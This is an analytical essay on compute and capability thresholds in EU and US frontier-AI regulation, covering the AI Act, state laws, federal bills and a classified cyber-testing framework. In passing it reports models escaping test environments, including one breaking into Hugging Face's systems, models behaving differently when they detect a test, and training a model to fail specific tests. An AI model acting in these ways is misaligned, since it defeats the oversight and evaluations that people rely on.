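The guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large initial training run as the same model, both before and after release. This avoids the trouble that version numbers cause for name-based rules. A developer can't escape its duties by renaming an update, and it doesn't have to repeat the whole process for every small improvement.

Under the Commission's relative compute threshold, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the upper class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. When a modification to an upper-class model exceeds the threshold, the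 modified version is also in the upper class.

The European Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. With a fixed figure, even a slight modification to a large model could have triggered the duties. But the Commission conceded that few modifications might currently reach one third of the original model's training compute, and much smaller ones can matter. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 405B on Llama 3.1 405B. One stage, which taught the model to prefer some answers to others, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP by Erben and colleagues' estimate, or roughly one part in 80,000 of the compute used in the original training. They found that the technique raised overall test scores only marginally, but they warn that methods that use so little compute can significantly improve particular abilities that bear on systemic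 risk.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a modified model by changes in its behaviour. This comes closer to what regulators care about, but it requires testing both versions, whereas a modifier can check the one-third rule with simple arithmetic.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute in a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. Developers know how much compute they used to train a model before they release it, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute correlates with capability, and it is expensive enough that a high threshold does not affect small companies. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not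 to determine which safeguards a model needs.

The claim about outside checks is the weakest of these. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate of training compute with its parameter-based estimate and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would be hard to catch from its own figures. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips it rented, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. When a developer publishes nothing, researchers must estimate compute from what they can learn about its model or hardware. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of such estimates, says the hardware method usually requires assumptions.

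Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the simple formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the technology changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

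Much of what happened next supports her. By 2025, even Erben and colleagues wrote that initial training compute had become less correlated with ability as developers relied more on synthetic data, later training and longer reasoning. They still considered compute the best measure available before release because the alternatives met the same requirements less well.

Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less than it seems. They proposed using compute only to find the most expensive projects early, and it still does that reasonably well. Hooker's objection applies fully only if regulators treat compute as a measure of danger. The AI Act falls somewhere between these two uses. Crossing the threshold brings all the extra duties at once, but a developer can contest them, and the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. Judging by DeepSeek V3, the Commission will probably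 need to use designation for more than rare exceptions.

Both of these mechanisms depend on judgment. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, with systemic risk as a flexible category. Developers also supply much of the evidence. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that they decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. A company that wants to rebut the presumption could choose tests on which its model does badly.

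### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

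More than 30 developers received requests, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, but the Commission did not publish the full list. There also seems to be no public count of notified models or of attempts to rebut the presumption. A company just above the threshold therefore has no precedent for how much evidence is enough.

The same article connects the requests to several incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No compute threshold could have settled whether the Act applied, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines narrow this gap slightly by treating a model as on the market if a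 company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. Once a model is on the market, the duty to manage its risks also covers its whole life, beginning with the initial training run.

The threshold itself has not moved. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed the figure since. Different people can update different parts of the scheme:

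| Part of the scheme | How it can change |
|---|---|
| Definition of a general-purpose model | EU legislators amend the Act |
| 10^23 FLOP and the one-third rule | The Commission revises its guidelines |
| "The most advanced models" | The level rises as the leading models improve |
| 10^25 FLOP | The Commission adopts a delegated act |
| Annex XIII criteria | The Commission adopts a delegated act |

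A delegated act is a legal measure that the Commission adopts under powers the legislators have given it. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" use one to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object and can extend this period to six. That is quick for legislation, but if training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles in six months or less. The Commission would have to base a new threshold on where it expects the leading models to be, rather than where they are when it starts drafting.

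Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the Commission raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. They wanted it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 already included older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Even the middle of that range would be a lot for the Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The low end would be manageable, so the case for raising the threshold depends partly on how many models exceed 10^25, which the Commission should know from its notifications but outsiders do not.

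They also considered a threshold that changes automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would follow the Act's relative definition without any new legal measure. However, a leading company could change its rivals' duties by choosing when to reveal the size of its training run.

The Commission could also measure relative capability directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes applying principal component analysis to scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so this statistical method can reduce dozens of scores to one or a few measures of general ability. The Commission could then see how close a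 model comes to the leading models, regardless of how much compute its developer used.

A measure like this would share the usual weaknesses of benchmarks and could be applied only to a finished model. But Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add benchmarks by delegated act. The Commission could keep compute as the trigger for notification before training and use test scores to classify the model when it is ready for release.

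## The 10^26 line in US frontier AI laws

American legislators also classify models by training compute, but their usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. This threshold first appeared as a stopgap in a presidential order, and three states have since written it into law.

### A temporary number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined in two ways. Under the first definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and using deception to escape human control.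 A model that met these conditions still counted if it had safeguards.

A company could dispute whether its model met that description, so the order required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until the department did so, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

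According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A model above the 10^26 line would therefore have used at least twice as many operations as any of them, and nobody could confidently predict its abilities. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after California legislators had already borrowed its threshold.

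### Two versions of SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill of 2024 that would have placed safety duties on developers of "covered models". The version that the state Senate passed in May covered a model that met either of these tests:

- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations;
- its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

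The second test was meant to keep capable models from falling outside the rule as training became more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024 would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. The May version would still have covered a model with that ability.

However, the first model known to exceed 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, so the 2024 model that developers were supposed to compare theirs with never existed. They would have had to estimate how well such a model would have scored.

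After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the ability test with a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began. The cost test made no difference at first, because any training run of that size cost more than $100 million, but it would have mattered once computing became cheaper. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its peak needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour that costs $140 million, so the final bill would have covered the model. At $1 an hour the same run costs $70 million, which is below the bill's threshold.

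The cost test thus helped keep the bill from covering too many models, but in adding it, the Assembly had given up the protection against efficient models. Starting in January 2027, the final bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. If developers had learned to build a dangerous model for $60 million, the agency could not have covered it by lowering the compute threshold.

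Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has neither refinement. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The strictest rules apply only to "large" developers, those with $500 million or more in revenue. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents.

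New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training compute cost of $100 million and also covered models distilled from larger ones. In March 2026 the legislature removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Removing the cost minimum made the law more likely to cover models it shouldn't, and removing the distillation provision made it more likely to miss models it should cover. But the shared language lets a developer calculate its training compute once and know whether it meets the compute threshold in both states.

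Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three laws as enacted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share their main priorities, so California's choices may spread further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, identifies which companies such policies should cover as one of the design choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

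### How many models are above the line

In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 such notable models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

There seems to be no published count of models above 10^26 FLOP for late 2026, and any count would be mostly estimates because developers of leading models seldom disclose their training compute. The trend behind the projections appears to have continued. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, published in December 2026, puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. Erben and colleagues found that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 would correspond to one of 1.1 to 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in November 2026. That fits the EconoTimes figure, but it can't show whether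 15 or 50 models have crossed the line.

The original reason for the 10^26 FLOP line no longer holds. In 2023 the line was at least twice the compute of the largest known training run, so a model just above it would have used more compute than any known model. Today such a model would not be unprecedented, and the line would have to be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to be in the same position.

A law could also target novelty directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points to the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a company needs permission to make any "new" chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and anything not on it is new. If AI law worked this way, models would leave the frontier category once regulators understood them, and nobody would have to keep adjusting a compute threshold.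 But every AI model is different, unlike batches of a listed chemical, so an official would have to judge whether a new model was similar enough to a familiar one. That would probably require the capability tests that drafters had hoped to avoid.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue test limits the effect of the growing number of models above the line. If 200 models exceed it in 2030, a few dozen companies may have developed them, and only those with $500 million in revenue will face the strictest rules. For smaller companies, the over-inclusion that worries the Center for Data Innovation will therefore mostly involve the lighter duties.

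The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed going further and making the company the main target. Characteristics of the developer, such as its total annual spending on AI research or compute, would trigger the law. Rules about particular models and uses would still have some role.

A threshold based on a company's research budget suits what frontier laws require, since companies secure models against theft and decide when to release them across all their projects. It is also harder to evade, because a developer can get below a compute threshold by distilling a large model into a small one, but doing so doesn't change its research budget.

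Existing laws provide only part of this benefit because they apply the company test in addition to the compute threshold. A large developer's published framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out a capable model trained with less compute.

Company size is also an imperfect proxy for danger, since a small group could build something dangerous with an efficient method and a huge company may have only harmless models. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything, because SB 53 would not count that laboratory as large, however capable its models were. Spending would be a better test, though regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research.

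### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft kept the 10^26 threshold but added a revenue test even for the lighter duties. A company would need revenue above $50 million to count as a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws have no such minimum. The federal draft would not have covered a laboratory with no revenue, however large its model.

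In July the two representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), which developed one part of the draft. It removes the revenue test for frontier developers and adds a spending test for the larger ones. It measures both revenue and spending over three years.

| Measure | Training compute | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | More than 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties |
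| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue for any duties; over $500 million a year for the strictest |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |

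A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI, or $60 million and $1.2 billion over three years, would count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Its revenue would be far below the threshold in the state laws. The Act requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion a year and sold nothing would not count as large.

Only very large developers would have to let licensed outside organisations assess whether they manage catastrophic risks adequately. The June draft had required this of every large developer.

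The Act also doesn't clearly say whether a developer that fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute used to train the original. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the other company's compute counts, a startup that lightly fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could become a frontier developer after a few days of work. The final SB 1047 had a separate threshold for the fine-tuning alone, 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million, and the EU's one-third rule serves the same purpose.

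How a law defines the models it covers would matter more under two newer proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An overly broad approval law could keep a harmless product off the market, whereas an overly broad reporting law adds some paperwork.

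### The October dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. That threshold is about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he also argued that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

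Anthropic's case for the lower line appears in the policy framework it published in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

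- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The company test was stricter than the revenue cutoff of around $100 million that Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had suggested earlier.

If the leaked draft kept this company test, Sacks's objection is much weaker than it sounds. A startup that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $40 million and spent $100 million on research would be exempt. The lower line would mainly affect companies in the middle, such as one with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which no state law covers. Anthropic's framework would also cover a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing, because a company can meet the test through either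 revenue or spending.

Sacks has a better point about what happens "eventually". AI companies' revenues are growing far faster than inflation, so the $500 million test will exempt fewer companies each year. Training at 10^25 FLOP will also keep getting cheaper. Anthropic proposed that an agency review the criteria at least annually, but this would help only if the agency could act on its findings.

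The argument for lowering the line to 10^25 is that a capable model may need less compute than the leading ones use. Anthropic thinks the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. But even a 10^25 line would miss some efficient models, such as DeepSeek V3.

Safety advocates objected that the same draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it would override the three state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the language on state law.

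### Who can move the line

SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of its definitions, but the 10^26 threshold is written into the statute, so the California legislature can change it only by passing another law. New York's RAISE Act gives regulators some power to make rules. The Great American AI Act draft would have had the director of a federal AI testing centre recommend changes every year from 2028. Recommendations give legislators better information but don't make an urgent change any faster.

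The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official is supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. More efficient algorithms usually mean that a dangerous model needs less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the official could not do so.

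The process would also be slow. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, and the largest training runs would grow 16- to 25-fold in that time at the earlier rate. A change would then need public notice and comment, which can take years, and could not take effect for another 180 days. The White House also reviews economically significant regulations, which typically adds several months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline for the agency or waiving some of the steps.

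Updating a threshold quickly is of little use if a court strikes the new one down. Suppose Congress copied the May 2024 version of SB 1047 and named no agency to update it. If the Commerce Department then announced that 7 × 10^24 FLOP was enough to match a 10^26 model of 2024, a developer could sue. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so the department would have to persuade the judges that its reading was right.

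Congress can avoid this problem by expressly giving an agency the power to define a frontier model, as the FRONTIER Act does for increases. But an official who may only change a compute figure can do nothing about a new kind of model that reaches the same ability with very little training compute.

Giving an agency very broad power also raises problems under two other doctrines. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency. Courts currently uphold a statute if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and even vague guidance is enough. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect the Court to become stricter. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

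The major questions doctrine is the more immediate obstacle. Courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance, and in 2022 the Supreme Court used this doctrine to reject a rule on power plant emissions. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI. A sceptical court might hold that Congress never clearly authorised this expansion, although the law's wording seems broad enough to allow it.

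Congress would do better to specify in advance which changes the agency may make. A statute could start at 10^26 FLOP, let the agency raise or lower that number, and expressly allow it to add capability tests for listed dangers such as help with biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover the models that present catastrophic risk could serve as the guiding principle. The EU AI Act already gives the European Commission comparable powers over the Act's compute threshold and benchmarks.

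## The classified benchmark in the 2026 US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The order doesn't mention training compute.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

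Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out is longer than a product cycle. The section ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

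The design is layered, like European signature law. The order specifies a kind of ability, and officials can change the test and the threshold without a new order. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes the instruction to "maintain" the process to mean that the process should keep up with the frontier.

### What is known of the framework

The White House met its deadline but has not published the result. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records in September. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found (60 pages) were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted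 partners may use a model before its release.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, only some employees may use the model, which stays in a high-security environment that logs who accesses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

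If a model has to meet both conditions, the framework would stop covering a dangerous hacking ability once it became common, as could happen under the EU's relative test.

The framework also leaves out open models. Testing before release would be more valuable for these than for closed models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if someone discovers a danger but can't recall downloaded copies of an open one. The exclusion does little harm while open models are well behind closed ones in hacking ability, but it does more harm as they catch up.

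### The case for a secret test

Published tests of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model for the test. When a rule sets a ceiling on scores, a developer would want its model to score low. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them while keeping the rest of its hacking ability, but without that knowledge it would have to weaken the model's hacking ability in general, which would serve the government's purpose.

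The drawback is that developers may not know in advance whether the order covers their models, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warns. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer can ask the government about a model in development, but testing can't settle the question until the model is largely trained, and by then the developer has spent most of the money. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because they would be handing an unreleased product to an American intelligence agency.

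Classification also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. Congressional auditors could check the reasoning behind the 2002 supercomputer threshold, but no outsider can do that with a classified one.

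A surprise designation as a covered model does a developer little harm if it only has to lend the model to the government for a month and may refuse. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and waited for official approval before a broad launch. If companies feel they can't refuse, the secret threshold works like an unpublished licensing rule. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't rely on the order to challenge the decision.

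The arguments for secrecy apply to the test tasks and perhaps to the exact threshold. They don't justify hiding how long a review can last, who may become a trusted partner or how many models the government has reviewed, since none of this would help a hacker.

### A public screen in front of the secret test

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that officials keep their detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls are a precedent, because the government has long published limits such as the bit length of encryption keys while keeping its assessment methods secret.

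Suppose the screen covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or scored above 60% on a published hacking test. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would know before training that the NSA would test the model, but not whether the model would exceed the secret threshold. If the model were harmless, the developer would lose only the time the test took. The screen can therefore be much broader than a rule that imposes heavy duties on every model it covers.

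However, a dangerous model that the screen missed would never reach the secret test. De Mooy acknowledges that developers can get around a compute threshold, and wants the government to monitor later training that changes a model's abilities and have the authority to update the screen. The government could also reserve the right to test any model below the screen that seemed dangerous, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, but developers would then lose some of the certainty the screen was meant to provide.

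The industry seems likely to accept at least the principle of capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes compute as at best an initial filter, and reports that capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' own safety frameworks.

### How test conditions change a score

A legal rule that uses a benchmark needs to specify how the tester runs the model, as well as the tasks and the pass mark, because that also affects the score.

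In a hypothetical test with 100 practice computer systems and a threshold of 50%, a model with a 30% chance of breaking into each system on any one attempt would score about 30% and not be covered. If another tester gave it five attempts per system and counted any success, its expected score would be 1 − 0.7^5 = 83%, assuming the attempts were independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same systems, but it could still be enough for the model to be covered. Better tools, clearer instructions or more computing time could have the same effect.

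Such differences also occur in ordinary testing. Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on a benchmark and got an average score of 0.55, which differed from other reported results. It attributed the difference to test settings but couldn't identify the exact cause, because testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

The right test conditions depend on the rule's purpose. For a ceiling on hacking ability, testers should give the model the tools and budget a determined attacker would have. For a floor, they should copy the buyer's normal working conditions, since a hospital doctor, for example, won't generate five summaries of a record and pick the best.

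Even a well-designed test can underestimate what people will later do with the model. De Mooy notes that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together and using tools, and she wants reviews to cover these systems. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen cars fitted with defeat devices did.

A classified benchmark also can't control what happens during training, when thieves could steal the model or the developer could use it internally. Asking developers for versions close to release gives a more accurate result, but delays it. Further training after the review can make the result outdated, so the rule has to specify which changes require a new test.

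### Saturation and leaked questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, reached this point sooner than even optimists expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd says he predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

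Saturation does less harm to a fixed threshold than to a relative one. If a score of 60% on a hacking test marks the point of danger, the test still works when every new model scores 95%, because all of them are dangerous. But a rule aimed at "state-of-the-art" models needs a test that separates the leaders from the rest. Once most models score between 93% and 96%, small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in ability, and officials need harder tasks. They then have to decide which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold.

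Test questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train models. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. If the pass mark for a government contract is 65%, the model passes only because of the leak.

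Classification keeps the test questions off the internet, but the NSA also has to keep them from the developer. If it sends the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, they will appear in the developer's records unless the two sides agree otherwise. Running the model on government computers avoids this but requires the developer to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable secret. Which arrangement the framework uses isn't public.

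### Chance near the cut-off

A test samples only some of the tasks that a model might face, so luck affects the score. Suppose a model would succeed on 68% of all possible tasks of a certain kind, and the threshold is 70%. On a test of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error, a measure of how much the score typically varies by chance, is:

√(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 100) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

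The model has about a 37% chance of scoring 70% or more and being misclassified. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.2 percentage points and the chance of misclassification to about 5%. But writing 1,600 good hacking tasks would be expensive, and each would have to stay secret.

Repeating the same tasks helps less. Epoch AI runs most models 8 or 16 times on some of its benchmarks, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers. But if the 100 tasks happen to suit the model, its score will be too high on every run.

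Retests also make it easier for a developer to get a model below the threshold by chance. A model that would succeed on 72% of all tasks has about a 29% chance of scoring below 70% on one test. If its developer can take three tests with fresh tasks and keep the lowest score, the chance rises to 64%. A rule should therefore limit retests or average them, and specify how to treat scores too close to the threshold to be conclusive. For a dangerous ability, the government might cover any model whose margin of error reaches the threshold. A hospital might instead require the whole margin to be above its minimum score.

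### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to deal with saturation is to combine many tests, so that new ones can replace those that have become too easy for models. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The difficulty is that 80% on an easy test may show less ability than 20% on a hard one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

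expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI doesn't know these values beforehand, so a computer searches for the ones that best fit all the published scores together.

The difficulty of two tests can be compared if the same model has taken both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and model B scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. By the formula, B's capability is about 14 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's, so the two difficulties are about 28 points apart. If model C scores 50% on the hard test, its capability is about 14 points above B's, even though C never took the easy test.

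Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The formula also shows how quickly scores on each test approach the maximum as models improve. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult at 145.4 points, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so ARC-AGI stops distinguishing between improving models sooner.

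| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

A drafter could use the index for a relative threshold, covering every model within 10 points of the highest score, for example. This would be much closer to the AI Act's definition of the most advanced models than a compute figure is. But the index has several weaknesses as a legal measure:

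- It leaves out a model unless at least four of its scores, after adjustment for guessing, are between 10% and 90%. If harder tests don't arrive in time, the most capable models could end up without an index value.
- New results can change old values, because the computer estimates everything together. A model could cross a legal line without changing at all, unless the rule specified one version of the index.
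- Each value has a 90% interval, apart from the two models that fix the scale. Models a few points apart may not really differ.
- Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. A regulator looking for small but capable models would need more data.
- Some of the scores come from the developers themselves, as Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows.

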